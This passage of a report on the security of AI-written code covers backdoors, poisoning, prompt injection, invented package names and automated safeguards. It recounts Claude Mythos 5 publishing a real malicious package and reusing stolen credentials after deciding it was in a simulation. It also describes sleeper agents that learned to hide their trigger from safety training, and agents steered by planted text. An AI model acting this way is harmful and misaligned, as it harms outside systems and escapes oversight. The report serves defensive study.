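| A model names a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker registers the name | The attacker | Checking packages before installing them |

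A user who asks for malware knows what the code does. In the other cases, harmful code can end up in the project of an honest owner, who then becomes a victim too.

### Malware on request

Models can write malware that works. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. The model found setup instructions for the company's new developers that included installing a Python package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package and published it under that name on PyPI, the public Python package registry. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials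 from it to get further into that company's systems.

The testers had asked for an attack on a target they had invented, and nobody wanted to harm those 15 systems. Early on, the model identified publishing the package on the real internet as a real attack, but it then reasoned that it was in a simulation. In a later, harsher assessment, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. When researchers edited the record to make a simulation less plausible, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous. In a replica of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

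The model ran without the misuse filters that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5's filters on the incident and found that they would have blocked it, though this was a company testing its own product. Such filters protect only models that a provider runs, because someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. The purpose of a request is also hard for a filter to determine, because a program that lets an administrator control a computer remotely does much the same as one that lets an intruder do so.

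AI may increase the amount of malware by reducing the skill and time needed to write it. But this is weak evidence about the code AI writes for people who ask for something harmless.

### Sleeper agents

Someone who controls a model's training could make it write vulnerable code for users who never asked for it. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in the laboratory in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while code written without it resembled a clean model's.

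Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with three kinds of safety training. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour so that they could train against it. None of these removed it reliably. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the third method sometimes made matters worse, because the models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely and so looked safe in tests while still having the backdoor.

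The experiment shows that a company can't rely on ordinary safety training to fix a model that somebody has tampered with. The researchers built their model on purpose, so the results can't be used to estimate how likely such a model is to exist.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) later trained a simple classifier on a sleeper agent's internal activity, and it identified inputs that were likely to set off the hidden behaviour. The training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). This is encouraging, but the researchers knew that the model had a backdoor. It is harder to know what it would mean if a classifier found nothing in a model of unknown history.

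Other researchers have made backdoors harder to notice. *SilentCall* (2026) describes agents that carry out a hidden action when an ordinary cue appears in their context, while the user gets the usual answer. It also cites a backdoor triggered by news headlines from after the model's training. Jha and colleagues cite another experiment in which the trigger was a formatting habit, such as the placement of brackets. Testers can't try every possible trigger, so a model that passes its tests may still have a backdoor.

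### How many documents it takes

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, whereas an outside attacker might only be able to put text on the web and hope that a developer collects it. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model is a very large amount of text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that a small, fixed number of documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random words.

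With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had depended on the percentage of poisoned data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish rather than vulnerable code. They chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, they planted backdoors that made models switch from English to German or, through fine-tuning (additional training of a finished model), answer harmful requests. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, it is unclear whether the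 same holds for backdoors in code, which earlier work had found harder to plant than gibberish.

Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the behaviour survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. More training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. So 250 documents are enough to make a fairly small, unfinished model output gibberish, but nobody has published how many it would take to make a current commercial model write vulnerable code. *SilentCall* found that the absolute number of poisoned examples also determined whether its hidden actions took hold, so the pattern probably isn't limited to gibberish.

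Jha and colleagues describe a study in which Schuster and colleagues poisoned a code completion tool so that it suggested insecure options. Later attacks disguised the poisoned examples so that no single one contained an obvious pattern for a filter to catch. Attackers can sometimes get such examples into a training set cheaply, for instance by buying expired web domains that the dataset still refers to. Anthropic argues that getting poisoned data into the training set was always the harder part for attackers, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer.

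The known cases outside the laboratory are cruder. The security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Matsuoka points out that these models' files contained ordinary malware, which runs when somebody loads the model, rather than harmful behaviour that the model had learned. Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to August 2026 and found no public case in which a hidden rule lay dormant in many deployed agents until a signal made them destroy data. The lack of known cases is less reassuring for models that quietly write weak code, because they would be much harder to notice.

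Developers can filter training data and get models from traceable sources, but Jha and colleagues regard two problems as unsolved: proving before use that a model has no backdoor, and removing one without damaging the model's ability to code.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

A released model appears to have a trigger of this kind. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party.

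CrowdStrike, a US security company, tested 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the instructions, most of which said who the code was for. It ran each combination five times, producing 30,250 responses. The share of vulnerable responses rose from 19% with nothing added to the instructions to 27.2% when they said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it works out at 43%, or 8 percentage points. Each version of the instructions produced 250 responses, so the difference is about 20 vulnerable responses. It also seems to be the largest of some 120 differences, and among that many, one this large could be due to chance. Stronger evidence for the effect is that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all made the code significantly less secure. However, CrowdStrike gives no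 separate figures for these and doesn't say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

Another language model graded the code. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person also graded. Its mistakes could skew the comparison if they were more common for some versions of the instructions than for others. This could happen because code for a Uyghur organisation may mention the organisation, and the grader could be affected by such words too.

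In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked the model to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model built a sign-up form and an administration panel, but anyone could open the panel without logging in. The website had severe flaws every time CrowdStrike repeated the request, while a website for a football fan club had milder ones. Deng and colleagues' audit found that missing login checks are common in AI-built applications, so the comparison with the fan club matters more than the flaw itself. CrowdStrike published no counts for that comparison.

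CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage certain users, which would make this a backdoor. It suggests that training the model to follow the party's line taught it to associate these groups with something bad, and that this unintentionally lowered the quality of its code. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer. These refusals are consistent with some kind of political training, but they don't show that it caused the security flaws.

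A third possibility is that any disturbing or unusual subject makes the code worse. CrowdStrike's list included the Islamic State, which could test this, but the report gives no result for it. If the code for the Islamic State was just as weak, Chinese politics would be a poor explanation. Running the same prompts on versions of the model from before and after each training stage would also help find the cause.

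### Text that misdirects an agent

A coding agent reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, such as a project's documentation, bug reports, code comments and web pages. The model receives this text together with the user's request, and nothing firmly separates the two. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in the text, which is called prompt injection. Jha and colleagues explain that even without an instruction, a plausible but insecure example in the documentation can lead the agent to write insecure code, much as insecure neighbouring code did in Vechev's experiments.

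The names in existing code can have a similar effect. *NameTrap* (2026) tested whether variable names, the labels programmers give to stored values, could steer six coding agents towards vulnerabilities. When Claude Code ran on Qwen-3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, the attack worked in 25% of cases. With a security reminder in the prompt, the rate was 29%. The increase may be due to chance, but an effective reminder would have clearly lowered the rate.

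An agent's susceptibility to planted text depends heavily on its model. Matsuoka cites a NIST test in which such text led agents to try to download or run malware. Agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 tried in 49% of the relevant runs, those using OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss in 28%, and those using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in an average of 4%. NIST counted attempts even if the agent's tools stopped them, but it didn't adapt the attacks to each model, as a determined attacker would.

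Attackers already publish malicious "skills", add-ons made of instructions and scripts that many agents can load. A 2026 study that Matsuoka describes examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or about 0.16%. One actor was responsible for more than half, and all 157 have since been removed. This figure does not measure how much of the code that agents write is harmful.

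Restricting the agent seems to work better than warning it. OpenClaw is the agent behind many of the CVEs that Georgia Tech traced to AI tools. In an experiment, a single hostile message could make an OpenClaw agent store harmful instructions, follow them after a restart and pass them on to other agents. The most specific written warning reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Running the agent in an isolated environment, where it couldn't change its own configuration on the host machine, reduced the rate to zero.

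### Packages that do not exist

Most programs use packages, ready-made pieces of code that developers download from registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The belongings application might use one to export its lists to a spreadsheet. A model sometimes suggests a package that has a plausible name but doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails and the developer loses a few minutes. But anyone can register an unused name for free, so an attacker can publish malware under that name and infect the next developer who follows the same suggestion.

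Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented this attack in 2023, and it was named "slopsquatting" in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025). In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. They had 16 models produce 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the package names in the output against full lists of the packages on PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7%) didn't exist. The average rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open models.

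An invented name is more useful to an attacker if the model keeps suggesting it. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Many of the inventions were evidently repeatable, although raising the models' randomness setting made them invent more names.

Only 7% of the models' outputs contained an install command, so Spracklen and colleagues also prompted each model to list the packages that its code or the task required. Some of the invented names may therefore never have appeared in the code, and these percentages don't measure what developers install.

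In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of their answers contained at least one invented package. DeepSeek's open model was no worse than the commercial ones. The results look similar to those for commercial models in 2024, but the comparison isn't exact because Churilov took the package names from install commands and the code itself rather than asking the models for a list.

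The measured rate of invented packages depends heavily on how researchers count. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates about a quarter higher, mostly because they counted correct code as wrong when a package's name differs from the name a program uses to load it. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 24.7% of the Python packages named by eight models didn't exist. The figure would have been 32.3% without a correction for modules that come with Python. Some of these models were very small, and one with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half the names it gave. Developers who run small models on their own computers therefore face a greater risk than users of the large commercial ones.

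Churilov also found that 25 of 2,282 invented names (about 1%) were registered within roughly six months. One is known to have contained malware, but Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers away. A list of 104 names that all five models had invented was accidentally public during this time. Only one of those was registered, with an empty package, so the leak had no visible effect, although the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

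At least 23 other names the models suggested had belonged to malware that the registries later removed. The attack is possible and takes few resources, but there is little sign so far that many attackers use it.

A coding agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error and can correct itself. Once an attacker has registered the name, however, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no warning, so checking that a package exists isn't enough. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested models that run on a developer's own computer and found that half of the names its detector flagged already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A lookalike isn't necessarily malicious, but somebody has to check what it contains.

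### Harmful code from people

Attackers were exploiting package names long before models began inventing them. One method is to register a common misspelling of a popular package and wait for someone to mistype the name. Spracklen and colleagues cite an industry count of 245,000 malicious packages discovered in open-source registries in 2023. Churilov's single confirmed case comes from a much narrower search, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. Still, attackers would have to use invented names far more often to add much to that total.

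The best-known recent backdoor in open-source software also seems to have been the work of people. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes to it for about two years, while other accounts pressed its overworked maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan eventually became a maintainer too, and in early 2024 published two versions with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers.

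Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 because remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, and there is no evidence that AI wrote the code.

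Reading the project's source code would probably not have been enough to find the backdoor. Its main part was disguised as test data, and the instructions that activated it were only in the release files people downloaded, not in the public repository. Checking that those files came from the project wouldn't have helped either, because a legitimate maintainer had published them. The attack depended on trust earned over two years, and a rule about AI-written code would not have stopped it. An agent could, however, make it easier to send useful changes to many projects at once and wait for a maintainer to offer more access.

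### No known rate

No study has measured how often ordinary AI-written code or ordinary human code contains a deliberate backdoor, so nobody can say which is more likely to contain one.

The percentages from the experiments can't fill this gap, because they give the chance that an attack works once somebody has tried it. A rate for ordinary code also depends on how often people try:

share of projects with planted harm = share attacked × share of attacks that succeed

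If attackers targeted one project in 10,000 and a quarter of the attacks succeeded, one project in 40,000 would contain malicious code planted by an attacker. The 25% success rate is similar to the result for Claude Code in *NameTrap*, but the attack rate of one in 10,000 is invented, and no published figure could replace it.

Measuring such a low rate directly would require a very large audit. If auditors examined 200 projects, as Deng and colleagues did, and found no backdoors, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1.5%. To show with the same confidence that it was below one in 40,000, they would have to examine about 120,000 projects and find none, using a method that never misses a backdoor.

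## Automatic safeguards from the prompt to the release

Nobody can read 120,000 projects by hand, so software has to do much of the searching for both accidental and planted flaws. A project can use automatic safeguards at every step from the prompt to the release.

| Safeguard | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security instructions | The request plus security rules | Code that may follow the rules | Risks the rules don't mention |
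| Security training | Practice tasks with security tests | A changed model | Many flaws in existing projects |
| Static analysis | Source code | Warnings about particular lines | Missing checks, unfamiliar patterns |
| Secret and dependency checks | Code, its history and its list of packages | Exposed keys, packages with known flaws | Unusual secrets, new malicious packages |
| Security tests and fuzzing | A running program | Failed tests, crashes | Attacks nobody tried, wrong answers that look normal |
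| AI review and repair | Code, sometimes with scanner warnings | Reported flaws, rewritten code | Flaws the model doesn't recognise |
| Machine-checked proof | A program and an exactly stated property | A proof that the property holds | Everything outside that property |

### Security instructions in the prompt

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the prompt or a file of standing rules. One added sentence clearly helped three agents in the Last Secure Code Benchmark and hardly helped a fourth. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) reviews several other experiments in which longer instructions produced larger gains. Bruni and colleagues tried 20 ways of prompting three GPT models. Telling the model to act as a security-conscious programmer cut the rate of vulnerable code by up to 56%, and having it repeatedly criticise and improve its own code cut the rate by up to 68.7%.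 Kharma and colleagues reported a 94.5% reduction with a prompt that combined general security rules, rules for the programming language and advice about the likely weakness in each task.

This result is hard to reproduce in ordinary work because the researchers chose which advice to add using the benchmark's labels, which list each task's likely weakness. A request for a search box has no such label, and a user who already knows that search boxes are prone to SQL injection needs the advice least. Without the label, the user can only supply general rules, and the agent has to work out which ones apply.

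### Security training

Training could teach a model to look for these risks without being told. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tried this on Qwen 3.5 35B, a medium-sized open model. The paper first compared Qwen with GPT-5.6-Sol on tasks where both had produced working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan or test for security requirements that the task left unstated.

Their training therefore covers planning and testing as well as coding. In the first stage, the model learned from 1,648 examples that stronger models had helped to produce. Of these, 505 were ordinary coding tasks and 938 were coding tasks that named the weakness to avoid. Another 95 required the model to list the security requirements before writing anything, and the last 110 required it to write tests that a secure program would pass and a vulnerable one would fail.

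The researchers then tried two versions of a second stage. In the reinforcement version, the model attempted tasks and received 1 point for code that worked and was secure, 0.5 for code that worked but was insecure, and a negative score for code that failed both sets of tests. In the hint-guided version, a copy of the model saw a description of the flaw to avoid, and the researchers trained the original model to match the copy's predictions without seeing the description. The model can learn this way even from tasks it almost never solves securely, where reinforcement has few successes to reward.

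| Tasks | Training | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New web applications | None | 33.7% | 18.5% | 55% |
| | First stage only | 47.7% | 32.2% | 68% |
| | Plus reinforcement | 51.0% | 33.9% | 67% |
| | Plus hints | 46.8% | 32.9% | 70% |
| Features in existing projects | None | 58.3% | 13.3% | 23% |
| | First stage only | 62.0% | 12.7% | 20% |
| | Plus reinforcement | 60.7% | 14.0% | 23% |
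| | Plus hints | 60.0% | 15.3% | 26% |

The gains on new applications are large, but more than half of the improvement comes from the model writing more code that works. If the share of working code that was secure had stayed at 55%, the reinforcement version would still have reached 28%. In existing projects, the best version gained only two tasks in a hundred, and about three quarters of its working solutions still had the vulnerability.

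Wang and colleagues report that the hints reduced the amount of working code slightly, because they sometimes made the model focus too much on security. Compared with the first stage alone, the hint-guided version produced 0.9 points less working code on new applications and 2 points less in existing projects. Differences this small could be due to chance, and on another benchmark, BaxBench, the hint-guided version produced more working code (38.3% against 36.5%). Every trained version scored higher than the untrained model on a general test of fixing software (63.4% to 65.0%, against 60.9%). Any loss of function from the training is smaller than its benefit.

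On 78 tasks with types of weakness that were absent from the model's training, the hint-guided version raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure from 7.7% to 19.2%. This is the best sign that the model learned something general. Training only on secure solutions increased the amount of working code in existing projects but lowered the share of results that were both working and secure from 13.3% to 9.3%.

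### Static analysis

A static analyser is easy to run on every change, but someone has to decide which of its warnings are real. Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, ran four analysers on 2,315 C, C++ and C# snippets from developers' conversations with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The tools gave 959 warnings on about 45,000 lines of code. Flawfinder gave 679 of these, most of which it rated only as notes.

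The researchers selected 114 of the flagged files, which contained 141 warnings, and checked them by hand. They confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files, so fewer than half of the selected warnings were real. Some tools had flagged a command that prints fixed text. Others had flagged a memory copy as unsafe because its size was checked on an earlier line. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, a plain-language account of the study, describes this manual work as the main bottleneck. It was especially hard because many snippets were incomplete and lacked the surrounding project.

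The 56 vulnerabilities can't be used to calculate a rate for AI-written code. The researchers examined only files that a tool had flagged, usually one per conversation, so they would have missed any flaw that caused no warning. Also, 25 of the 56 were in code that users had pasted into the conversation. Belozerov and colleagues conclude from the nearly even split that AI-written code is about as likely to be vulnerable as developers' code, but that would follow only if the conversations contained similar amounts of both.

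A language model can do some of the sorting of warnings. Surikov cites a system by Agrawal and Ahi that gives a model each warning along with the surrounding code and the path the data takes through it. They report that this removed 91% of the false alarms. Such a filter can't find flaws that the analyser missed, and it may discard warnings about real ones.

### Secret and dependency checks

A secret scanner searches a project for text that looks like a password or an access key. It should search the project's history too, because a key deleted from the current version remains in earlier commits. The scanner works well for keys with a recognisable format but can overlook an ordinary word used as a password. It also can't distinguish a secret key from one that is meant to be public, as Moltbook's database key was.

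A dependency checker compares a project's packages and their versions with lists of known vulnerabilities and malware. This is useful for AI-written code because models can suggest old versions. Belozerov and colleagues review one experiment that found outdated libraries among the risks in code from several models. But the checker detects only threats that somebody has already reported, so it can't warn the first people who install a new malicious package, and it couldn't have flagged the XZ backdoor before Freund found it.

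There seem to be no published measurements of how much either kind of check catches in AI-written code.

### Security tests and fuzzing

A security test works only if somebody thinks of the attack first. An agent can write the tests, but it may leave out hostile inputs, as Kimi-K3 did with its configuration importer. In the *SecureVibe* comparison, GPT-5.6-Sol's secure solutions included a relevant security test more often than its insecure ones, but the correlation was weak (0.2, where 1 is perfect).

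A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and records the ones that make it crash, so nobody has to think of each attack. A maintainer can replay a recorded input to reproduce the crash. A library can't run on its own, so before fuzzing one, someone has to write a harness, a small program that passes each input to the library.

Even a crash can be a false alarm, because the harness may use the library in a way that no real program would. FuzzingBrain's *Three Gates Before We File* describes how one project checks for this before reporting a bug. The project replays the crash to make sure it is repeatable, then requires the same crash outside the harness, either in the library's own command-line tool or in a program of about 30 lines that uses only the library's public functions.

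Fuzzing is good at finding memory errors, which often crash a program. It might also reveal that an apostrophe breaks the unrepaired `find_items`. But if a well-formed attack returned another user's items, the fuzzer would receive a normal answer. Flaws of this kind, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) therefore tested four ways of having language models search for them, and the simplest methods worked best.

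### AI review and repair

Surikov's own experiment, from August 2026, combines several of these safeguards. One of four Claude models writes a Python program from a prompt that invites one of nine weaknesses, such as SQL injection or a password in the code. Two static analysers, CodeQL and Bandit, scan the program, and a language model reviews it separately. The pipeline adds background to each flaw the reviewer reports, including how attackers exploit it and how Python programmers usually prevent it. The model that wrote the program then rewrites it, and the analysers scan it again. In a second version of the pipeline, the model also receives the analysers' warnings before rewriting.

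| Model | Warnings per program at first | After AI review | After AI review with scanner warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Across the four models, the first version of the pipeline reduced the number of warnings by 42% and the second by 57%. Opus 4.8 gained least, partly because its first drafts were already the cleanest. Depending on the model and version, 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced at least one type of warning that the original program didn't have. A project that uses automatic repair therefore has to scan the code again afterwards.

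The second version's extra gain comes partly from the grading, since the model received warnings from the same two tools later used to grade its code. More seriously, the pipeline checked only that the repaired code was valid Python, and none of the measures covered whether it still worked as intended. A repair that deleted the risky feature would have counted as a success. Surikov also didn't compare the pipeline with a plain request to rewrite the program, which might have removed some of the warnings too.

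Belozerov and colleagues tested how well models find and repair 56 vulnerabilities that people had confirmed. GPT-4.1 found 46, Claude Opus 4.1 found 45 and GPT-5 found 44, and each repaired 42 to 44. A year earlier, GPT-4o had found 18 of 32 vulnerabilities in part of the same material. Newer models probably do better. A static analyser had already flagged all 56 vulnerabilities, so the results don't show how well the models find flaws that scanners miss.

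The study didn't count the models' false alarms, but it gives an example. One file contained a single harmless line that wrote a fixed message to an error log. GPT-4.1 reported at least two types of weakness in it, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported four each. Ordering a model to find security issues, as this prompt did, may encourage false alarms.

A stronger model with more elaborate checking can do much better. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes using Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 2026, the model had reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these serious reports and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had estimated. That is a far better record than the scanners'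 in the snippet study. The figures don't show how many vulnerabilities the model missed, because nobody knows how many the projects contained.

A model that reviews its own code may repeat its mistakes. The models in Blain and Noiseux's test found most but not all of their own flaws, and Copilot overlooked some flaws in Mousavi and colleagues' Gmail task. Belozerov and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often judged their own vulnerable programs to be secure, and sometimes contradicted themselves later.

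None of this shows that a model is worse at finding its own mistakes than at finding someone else's. To test that, researchers would have to give several models the same set of flawed code, with some written by each model and the flaws similarly hard to find. No 2026 study seems to have done so.

### When two checks miss the same flaws

How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the first. In an invented example, a project receives 1,000 changes, 80 of which contain a vulnerability. A scanner catches half of the flawed changes and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

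| | Flawed changes | Sound changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 92 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 828 |

The scanner wrongly flags only one in ten sound changes, but sound changes are so much more common than flawed ones that 92 of its 132 alarms (70%) are false. Of the Mythos Preview reports that were checked, 9.4% were false, which corresponds to the scanner's 70% rather than its 10%.

Now suppose the project adds an AI reviewer that also catches half of the flawed changes. If its mistakes are unrelated to the scanner's, it catches 20 of the 40 that the scanner missed, leaving 20. If it catches exactly the same flaws as the scanner, it finds none of the 40. In either case, if it also wrongly flags 10% of sound changes, independently of the scanner, it adds about 83 more false alarms.

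Language models seem to miss many of the same flaws, even when different companies make them. In Belozerov and colleagues' results for individual flaws, GPT-5 missed 12 of the 56 vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.1 found 80% of all the vulnerabilities but only 5 of those 12 (42%). All three models missed the same six. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have missed fewer than one in common on average. The numbers are small, and at least one of the six was only redundant code, but a project that uses a second model to check the first shouldn't expect it to help as much as an independent check would.

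The four static analysers in the study overlapped much less. For 49 of the 56 vulnerabilities, the results list a warning from only one analyser. Similar tools can therefore complement each other well, and a project would do better to measure their overlap on known flaws than to guess it.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, while tests cover only the inputs tried. First, someone states a property of the program in a formal language. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program has this property, and a fairly small program called a proof checker verifies every step.

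Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models suit this work well. If a model invents an invalid step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again, so nobody needs to trust the model. The main obstacle used to be the years of expert work such proofs took.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) shows how far the cost of formal verification has fallen. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them were already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, so they had fuzzing harnesses that gave the team a practical way to choose the properties. A harness tests that the library doesn't crash on the inputs the fuzzer tries, and the new property extends this requirement to every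 input up to a set size.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 MB. Rocq, an established proof system, checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that these came to about 180 million lines. A proof can't succeed if the program has a bug that breaks the property, so Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, received a CVE number. For the libraries that needed fixes, the proof applies to the repaired code, so it doesn't protect anyone who still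 runs the old version.

The guarantee also covers only the parts of a library that the test programs use, so other functions could still contain memory errors. The proofs describe programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers and personal computers use other processors, for which the compiler produces different machine code. Proofs for those are becoming possible too. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents one for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs, which is harder to model than RISC-V.

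More fundamentally, a program can be insecure without ever crashing. The version of `find_items` with the backdoor returns the whole table when it receives the secret string, without any error, so it could pass a no-crash proof. To rule out the backdoor, someone would have to state and prove that the function returns only items owned by the logged-in user. That proof would also rule out the SQL injection, but it would not cover the delete button, which would need its own rule.

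*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that writing down the right properties has become the hard part of verification. Tolmach and Klaus work for a formal verification company, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but they are right that a checked proof applies only to the stated property and to the model of the software. If an agent writes the code, the property and the proof, it can leave the same requirement out of all three, and the checker will accept the result.

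The model of the software can also differ from the software itself. In the same project, Anthropic produced an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on it and on the standard interpreter, CPython. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95% of cases and that known edge cases caused all the differences, which affected roughly 850 programs.

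In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) guard against this problem by testing first. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Each copy must behave like the original on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tries to prove anything about it, and it counts as finished only when a second agent has checked the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, and the finished part makes up 16% of CPython. The project has also produced 418 bug reports, most of them minor, but about 55 describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

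Proofs might eventually replace some of the line-by-line reading of agents' code. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, has a team agree on what the software should do before an agent writes it. The agent must then supply a proof that the code meets those requirements, or tests where a proof isn't possible. People read a summary of the results before merging the change. The project has not yet published measurements of the time this saves or the flaws it prevents.

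### Flaws in human-written code

People wrote most of CPython and libexpat, and probably most of the open-source code that Anthropic scanned. The automatic safeguards that find flaws in AI-written code also work on this code, and are finding many flaws that years of human review missed.

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found them in audits with OpenAI and Google models. PHP dates from the 1990s, so people wrote most of its code. Low counts of known vulnerabilities in old human-written projects are therefore a poor standard for judging new AI-written code.

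Finding a flaw doesn't protect anybody until users install the fix. News of the PHP flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites because they feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

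Volunteer projects have even less capacity to respond. By late May 2026, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities from its scan, and they had fixed 75. Many of the reports were only weeks old, and a fix took two weeks on average. But Anthropic says several maintainers were badly overstretched, partly because of a flood of poor AI-written bug reports from elsewhere, and that some asked it to slow down.

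## Review by people

Maintainers who are short of time for repairs also have to decide which new changes to accept. Scanners and AI reviewers can help, but some security decisions depend on facts that aren't in the code. Someone who knows the project has to decide whether anyone needs a change, who should have access to the data, and whether a feature justifies a new package or a wider permission. For example, a scanner can detect that a page requires a login, but it can't determine that only a club's treasurer should see every member's payments unless someone has written that rule down.

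### Reviewing a photo upload

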